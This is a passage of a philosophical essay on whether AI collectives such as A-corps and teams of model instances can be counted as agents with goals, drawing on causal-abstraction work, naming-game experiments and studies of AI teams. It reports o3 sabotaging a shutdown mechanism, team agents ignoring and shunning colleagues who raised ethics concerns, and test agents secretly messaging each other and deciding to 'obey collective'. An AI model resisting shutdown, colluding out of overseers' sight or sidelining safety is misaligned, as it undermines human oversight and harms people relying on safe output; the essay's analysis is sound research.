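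But the number of A-corps on a register depends on what people choose to register. The company could register its three teams as one A-corp or as three. Arbel and colleagues consider the danger that AIs will create a new A-corp for every instance, and reply that fees and capital requirements would discourage this, just as large companies don't set up a million subsidiaries to deal with customers. They also admit that one A-corp may contain several clusters of behaviour that are agents in some sense, and that an instance may care about its own survival as well as the A-corp's. An A-corp with two rival factions may eventually go bankrupt, but until then it is registered as one unit despite having two sets of goals.

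So registration by itself gives thin identity, while thick identity depends on goals. Someone who denies group attitudes can't count a team as one unit on the grounds that it has one set of goals, but she may be able to use the members' goals instead.

The twins suggest that someone who denies group attitudes can still count AI collectives. When each twin is happy if either gets her way, we can explain why the law has to punish both by what Anna wants and what Betty wants, without a third want that belongs to the pair. A fine may likewise deter an A-corp because the instance with the main key needs the money for *its* goals. Arbel and colleagues define agents by their behaviour, as entities or collections of entities that act to bring about fairly coherent goals, and they deny that their proposal requires anything to be conscious. It seems enough for deterrence that the members' goals fit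 together.

### Do matching goals give a number?

Clusters of matching goals are hard to count. Suppose all six instances run the same model and have the same instruction, to help the customer. If each of them wants the customer to get help from somebody, they have one goal between them. But each may instead want to be the one who helps. Philosophers call such goals *indexical*. Arbel and colleagues point out that most people's goals are like this. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. If the instances' goals are indexical, they have six goals and are rivals, although we might not notice until there is only one customer to help.

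There is a little evidence about which kind of goal current models have. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown resisted somewhat more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. They may be right, but the researchers also told the models that they would never run again, which could have had the same effect on a model that didn't care about copies.

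Even when we know the goals, they may not sort the instances into a definite number of units. Suppose the company tells four instances to book a customer one flight. Each has a view about the day:

| Instance | Days it will accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | Monday |
| 2 | Monday or Tuesday |
| 3 | Tuesday or Wednesday |
| 4 | Wednesday |

We could put instance 1 with instance 2 and instance 3 with instance 4, which makes two units. Or we could put 2 with 3, since both accept Tuesday, and leave 1 and 4 on their own. That makes three units, and we can't merge any two of them without a conflict. If the members of a unit must have exactly the same goal, there are four. We could always prefer the smallest number, but that would be our decision, not something we found in the instances' goals.

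Matching goals also aren't enough to make a unit. Two instances in different cities may both want customers to be happy and never affect each other. Punishing one for what the other did would be pointless unless it changed what the other could achieve. So the members must also be connected, for example by sharing information or money. Someone who denies group attitudes can accept this requirement, since she can describe all these connections by talking about the members.

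She has more trouble with members who work for a goal they don't share. Arbel and colleagues imagine one copy of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the first controls the A-corp, it may give the second some of the A-corp's resources in return for researching taxis to the airport. The A-corp can then pursue the trip to Istanbul coherently, although one of its members would rather go to Copenhagen. If she counted by agreement among all members, she would split the A-corp in two. She could look only at the members who control the money, but then she has to say how much control is enough.

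The opposite problem arises if three instances all want a safe release but, like the playground panel, reach contradictory judgements by voting. They share a goal, yet the team can't act on its judgements until it changes its procedure. In both cases, whether the team behaves as a unit depends on its organisation as well as its members' goals. List and Pettit would take that as a reason to credit the team with goals of its own. Someone who disagrees can include the organisation in her description of the team and still count it as one, without supposing that it wants anything.

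All of these counts assume that the instances have goals, and whether a philosopher can assume this depends on why she denies group attitudes. If her reason is that groups aren't conscious, she will probably say that the instances have no attitudes either. She then can't count agents or teams by what they want. But if she agrees with Rupert that a group's attitudes add nothing to an explanation that already mentions its members' attitudes, she can allow that instances have goals and teams don't. Denying that groups have attitudes would then give her a reason to treat the agent differently from the team, which denying that groups exist could not.

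She would still have to tell them apart. Arbel and colleagues note that what looks like a single AI agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models. If the household's assistant was such an ensemble before it started any copies, it was already a group, and her argument against group attitudes applies to it too.

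## Can an AI collective be described as having a goal if either denial is true?

An engineer at the company with six instances might say that the testing team's goal is to keep faulty software from reaching customers. She could mean that attributing this goal to the team is a good way to predict what it will do (the *predictive* meaning). For example, if someone hides a fault in an unusual place, the team will probably look there, and if one kind of test stops working, it will probably try another. She could also mean that the team has a state that represents the goal and guides its actions (the *representational* meaning), perhaps a line in a shared plan that instances 4, 5 and 6 consult before each test.

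A goal can help us predict what a team will do even if nothing in the team represents it. Suppose each instance checks only whether its own third of the program matches a specification, and no instance or document mentions customers. The engineer may still predict the team well by supposing that it wants to protect customers. A goal can also guide the three instances without helping us much to predict what the team will do, for example if they consult the plan constantly but keep undoing each other's repairs.

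The same distinction applies to a single AI agent. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, describe older programs that store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so a programmer can look up their goals. Agents based on language models usually store no such list, and people infer their intentions from what they do. Researchers can also look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moves through a grid towards a target square. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones, then used probes, which decode information from a model's internal activity. They found a coarse map showing roughly where the agent and the target were. An agent could encode a target's location without wanting to reach it, but this agent's moves broadly fitted what the probes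 found.

### Making the predictive meaning precise

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the predictive meaning. It starts from a *causal game*, a diagram of a situation in which one or more parties make decisions. Arrows show which decisions, chance events and outcomes affect which others. Each item has a mechanism, the rule for how it depends on the items that point to it. A decision's mechanism is a policy, such as "reject any version that fails two tests".

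A policy can depend on other mechanisms. For example, if customers start to mind late releases more than faulty ones, an instance might switch to rejecting only versions that fail five tests. To find out whether the instance is an agent, we propose a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and ask whether the instance's policy is rational given that function. "Rational" usually means that the policy is a *best response*, which means that no other policy would bring a higher utility on average with the other mechanisms as they are. The policy has to be rational in every circumstance the model allows, including ones that never arise.

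This definition is too broad if we can choose any utility function. If we assign every outcome the same utility, every policy is a best response, so even the weather counts as an agent. Calling the weather an agent in this sense can't lead to false predictions, because it doesn't predict anything.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two circumstances. This excludes things that never adapt. But something that changed its policy for no good reason would still pass if we gave it a constant utility function. We therefore also have to check that the proposed goal rules something out.

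### When a simpler model is faithful

To apply this to a group, we need a detailed model that includes every member, a simpler model with a single decision-maker, and a way to translate from the first to the second. For the testing team, the detailed model might contain three reports, one from each instance, and the simpler one a single verdict. The translation might turn the three reports into "reject" if at least two are unfavourable, and turn a change in what the instances know about customers into a change in what the single decision-maker knows.

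The simpler model is a faithful *abstraction* of the detailed one if two procedures give the same probabilities. In the first, we change the detailed model, let the members respond, and translate the result. In the second, we translate the change first and then let the single decision-maker respond. The probabilities should match for every change we know how to translate, and also when we change nothing. In a *strong* abstraction, every change we could make to the simpler model also corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

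If the single decision-maker in a faithful model is a non-trivial agent with an informative utility function, we can treat the members as a collective agent with the goal that function describes.

### A goal that neither part has

The best example in the paper is a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. An *actor* chooses what to do, and a *critic* predicts how much reward each choice will bring. The actor tries to get a high score from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, but neither tries to maximise the reward itself.

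Suppose such a program chooses routes for parcels, and its reward is praise from the customer. A parcel arrives early 70 per cent of the time on the fast route and 20 per cent of the time on the slow route. The customer praises 90 per cent of early deliveries and 10 per cent of late ones. An accurate critic gives the fast route a score of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and the slow route 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the actor picks the fast route.

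Now suppose the customer starts a job with morning shifts and prefers parcels to come late, so the two rates of praise swap. The critic's scores become 0.34 for the fast route and 0.74 for the slow one, and the actor switches to the slow route. A single agent that wanted praise would have chosen the same route as the actor in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, so a model with one praise-seeking agent is a strong abstraction of the model with an actor and a critic.

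This solves a puzzle that Zachary Kenton and colleagues raised. A standard test for incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence when parcels arrive, yet the program as a whole seems to have one. They had proposed the single-agent model but hadn't explained why it was legitimate.

The abstraction covers changes to the routes, the arrival times and the customer's tastes, but not changes to the critic. If an engineer tampered with the critic so that it always preferred the slow route, the actor would take the slow route even when that brought less praise. The simpler model has no change corresponding to this tampering. So "the program pursues praise" is true for a certain range of circumstances, which we have to specify.

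It is less clear whether the program in the example has a goal in the representational sense. The critic's scores carry information about praise and guide the actor, but they represent how much praise each route *would* bring, which is more like a belief than a goal. Nothing in the program needs to represent praise as something to aim for.

### When no collective agent can appear

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some collections of parts can't form a non-trivial agent. Suppose the members never change their policies, however the other mechanisms change, and the simpler model preserves every difference in the information that the members' decisions depend on. Then in a strong abstraction, the single decision-maker that represents them never changes its policy either.

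The condition about information matters. Suppose three instances handle complaints by a fixed rule, refunding small claims and refusing large ones. If the simpler model records that a complaint came in but not its size, a rise in large claims will make the team look meaner, even though no policy has changed.

Whether a team of language models is an agent in this sense depends partly on whether our diagram treats instructions as information or as circumstances. Unless somebody retrains it, a language model responds to any given text with fixed probabilities. If we count everything an instance reads as information, including its instructions, its policy never changes. The result then rules out a non-trivial agent at the level of the team too, provided the simpler model keeps all that information. If we instead treat new instructions as a change of circumstances, the policy can change.

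Instances that have the same goal don't necessarily form a collective agent. Suppose two instances each choose between an old and a new file format. Each gets a utility of 2 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if they choose differently. If both are using the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may keep using it. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format, so modeling the instances as one agent misses the possibility that they stay with the old one.

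In a variant of this example, each instance assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick the new format, and the single-agent model is faithful. So whether instances with the same goal form a collective agent can depend on how they reason about each other.

### Five countries and three voting rules

To test the idea on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the pollution of his own country, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers lowered *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated where the countries' pollution levels would settle.

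The simpler model has only five decision-makers, the countries. Each has a utility function of the form *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², which makes its best response *q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*. A country therefore cuts its own pollution when the world total rises. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' goals. They then tested the model on 500 more examples against a baseline that ignored the changes and always predicted the original pollution levels.

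They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report how much they value each level of pollution, the country chooses the level with the highest total value, and payments make honesty each citizen's best option. Under the median rule, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the random-dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
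|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each citizen's function, so a country using the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule is bound to behave like an agent with that sum as its goal. The remaining error comes from the researchers' estimate of that goal. The median rule does not guarantee such behaviour, so its result is better evidence that countries can behave like agents.

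Under the random-dictator rule, each country pursues, on any one occasion, the goal of whoever won the draw. But the winner changes from draw to draw, so the country has no single goal that would let us predict what it will do.

The baseline is also weak, because it assumes that nothing will change. The simulation shows that treating countries as agents is better than making that assumption. It doesn't show that we need the countries' goals to explain anything, because the detailed model of the citizens produced the results, and the network started from information about every citizen. Jørgensen and colleagues recommend the simpler model for cases where the detailed one is unknown or takes too long to compute.

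### Did the citizens have a reason to lie?

The simulation doesn't test Moen's objection about strategic voting, because none of its rules gives a citizen a reason to lie.

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the payments ensure that no one gains by lying, and the calculation assumes honest reports. Under the median rule, someone who wants less pollution than the middle voter can change the result only by voting for more than the middle voter wants, which makes things worse for him. A randomly chosen dictator gets what he asks for, so he has no reason to lie. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to these rules because they use payments, preferences along a single scale, or chance.

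The good results for two of the rules therefore support a claim Moen already accepts, that we may have to treat a group as an agent if its members have good reason to be honest. Testing his objection properly would require a procedure like the playground panel's.

Even then, lying might not make the group less predictable. Suppose Ben regularly lies to keep playgrounds open and usually succeeds. We could predict the panel's recommendations quite well by supposing that it wants to keep playgrounds open, and much less well from its official beliefs about climbing frames. Strategic voting may therefore undermine a group's beliefs, in the predictive sense, more than its goals.

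### What each denial takes away

The mathematics doesn't require groups to exist. The simpler model contains variables, such as a country's level of pollution, and a variable isn't an object with citizens as parts. Someone who denies that there are countries can still say that certain people, who vote under a certain rule, together emit a certain amount, and that a model with one decision-maker predicts this amount well. Similarly, an engineer can calculate with a car's centre of mass without believing it is an extra part of the car.

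Organicists and nihilists can use a variable to predict what a single AI instance does, just as they can for a team. So denying that groups exist doesn't change the predictive meaning of saying that an instance or a team has a goal.

Denying that groups exist needn't rule out goals in the representational sense either, as long as several things can have a goal together. If every goal must have a single owner, the denial does rule them out, but for the individual instance as well as for the team.

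If groups have no attitudes, then a team cannot have a goal in the representational sense, because no state of the team can be its goal. Each instance may still have a goal that matches the line in the shared plan, but on this view the plan is just a text that the instances use. Functionalists will disagree, as they did about Amazon's strategy.

Someone who denies that groups have attitudes can also describe an AI collective as having a goal in the predictive sense. But they must disagree with interpretivists and treat the team's utility function as a convenient fiction. Jørgensen and colleagues' account is compatible with either view, since they define agency by behaviour but say there may be more to it.

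### States distinct from the members' own

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, makes a stronger claim. It discusses how AI might progress from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly at a human level, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is more capable than large organisations of people. One possible route is for many AGI agents to form group agents, such as fully automated corporations. The report cites List and Pettit and says that these group agents may have "representational and motivational states distinct from their constituents".

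Fourie reports that List defines an intentional agent as something that can act on these two kinds of states, which correspond to beliefs and desires. So Genewein and colleagues are using the representational meaning.

How much Genewein and colleagues are claiming depends on what they mean by "distinct". They may mean that a group's view can differ from the view of every member, as when the panel hired a contractor against every member's judgement. Someone who denies group attitudes can accept this, since the votes and the rule explain the decision. Genewein and colleagues may also mean that the group has states of its own, in addition to any its members have. Someone who denies group attitudes has to reject that, and the contractor example doesn't prove her wrong.

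The example also concerns a judgement, whereas a motivational state concerns what to aim for. Stoutland's corporation with a compromise sales target is a closer fit. But if AI instances ran such a corporation, the instances themselves might also aim for the compromise figure once they had adopted it.

Most of what Genewein and colleagues say about collectives doesn't depend on this claim. They also imagine economies of AI agents that solve problems through auctions and prices, which could work even if the economy itself has no goals. Other collectives might consist entirely of copies with closely matching goals, and wouldn't need a separate collective goal. A collective of either kind might be far more capable than any of its members even if no group has attitudes. Genewein and colleagues describe emergence in systems of many agents as "poorly understood".

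### Conventions that no agent aimed at

Populations of language-model agents can show patterns that single agents don't. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents played a naming game in pairs. Each picked a word from a short list, and both gained points if the words matched and lost points if they didn't. Although each agent remembered only its last few encounters, populations settled on a single word. They also favoured some words over others even when agents on their own showed no preference.

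Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that a population can reverse its members' individual preference. Agents based on Meta's Llama model individually preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended towards "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents based on four different models had nearly identical tendencies, but populations based on two of the models settled on "her" and those based on the other two settled on "his". When agents based on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 63 per cent in small populations to 100 per cent in large ones.

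The scoring rewarded agents only for matching their current partner, which is a reason to doubt that these populations want to agree, or that large ones want to say "African". *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), written by the researchers who ran the original experiment, adds that the instructions didn't mention the size of the population, or even whether there was one. It is hard to see how an agent could have been aiming at agreement across a population it hadn't been told about. The agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) also have no explicit incentive to bring about a consensus.

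Flint and colleagues could also predict what large populations would do without mentioning any goal. They let *x*ₖ be the fraction of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and wrote

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The fraction falls as agents leave state *k* and rises as encounters bring others into it. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand depending on the model and the words, the simulations ended where the equation predicted. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) likewise reports that the tools of statistical physics can describe how such populations reach agreement.

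These results show that we can't predict a population's behavior just by testing its members one at a time, but they are weak evidence that it has a goal, even in the predictive sense. A ball reliably rolls to the bottom of a bowl, but we learn nothing more about it by saying that it wants to get there. If the population were pursuing "African", it should find other ways to spread the word when the usual one stopped working. The agents would more likely drop the word as soon as it stopped earning them points. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether agreement in such populations comes from collective reasoning, systematic bias or chance. Of these, only collective reasoning would look much like pursuing a goal.

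### Guesses that have to add up

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl 2025) comes closer to finding a collective goal. In its main experiment, ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is four short and all ten agents add one, they overshoot by six, so a group whose members all react the same way tends to swing above and below the target.

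Riedl tested for *synergy*, information about the group's future that several agents' guesses contain together but no single agent's guesses contain alone. He found signs of it under all the instructions he tried. But the agents developed stable, differing roles that complemented each other in reaching the target only when the instructions gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do. Riedl describes these groups as integrated and goal-directed, though he doesn't attribute human-like thought to the agents.

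Such a group behaves rather like a single guesser closing in on a number, which is reasonable evidence that it has a goal in the predictive sense. But this doesn't show that the group has a state that represents the goal. Riedl's measure uses only the guesses, and it concerns how well they predict later guesses and totals. We may be able to predict a storm from a barometer and a wind vane together when we couldn't from either alone, but the instruments don't represent a storm as something to bring about. The goal of hitting the target also came from the game Riedl set the agents, so it was hardly a goal that only the group had.

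### Teams that neglect safety

More practical experiments compare a team with a single agent based on the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave both twelve tasks in consulting and software. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on business goals and worse on ethics than the single agent. One might conclude that the team cares more about profit than its members do.

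But Shen and colleagues' transcripts suggest another explanation. Agents with narrow jobs, such as preparing financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal. When other agents raised concerns by email, their fellow agents ignored them and later stopped writing to them. The gap also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in one of the two software tasks, but stayed the same in the other.

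Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They are supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they can't do both. To catch enough cases, they would have to treat at least 27 of every 100 patients. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average would be at least $1,445. Across five models, single agents caught an average of 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams of nine. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

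Rupert would expect a result like this, since what the members did and failed to do explains most of the difference. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviour explained less of it. The second task also shows the risk of predicting a team's behaviour from a supposed goal. Teams based on a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model did 59 points worse than a single agent at catching sepsis, but only 3 points worse at avoiding misinformation. Anyone who had concluded from the sepsis task that these teams care little about safety would have predicted the news results wrongly.

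Srinivasan and colleagues also gave some teams something like a written goal. A manager agent wrote a document about the safety of the whole system and shared it with all the coders. These teams caught a share of the sepsis cases 15 percentage points higher than teams without the document, but their members did not test the program or notice harm more often. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the share by 26 points and led to more testing.

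So a text that represents the goal can affect what a team produces without making any member take responsibility for the whole product. The experiment is consistent with both views of group attitudes. A functionalist could say that the document and the responsible coder are both part of how the team has its goal, while someone who denies group attitudes could say that one coder had the goal and the others had read a document.

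In a 2026 incident, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately during tests found a way to leave each other messages and developed shared conventions, roles and commitments. They came to speak of a collective that had claims on them. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, quotes one agent's written reasoning: "We should obey collective". He thinks the agents together were less than a corporate agent but more than a statistical aggregate, and notes that they had no unified procedure for making decisions.

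An agent that reasons in this way treats the collective as something that can make demands. People who make either denial can accept that this affects what the agent does, because the messages it obeys come from other agents and even a false belief can affect behavior.
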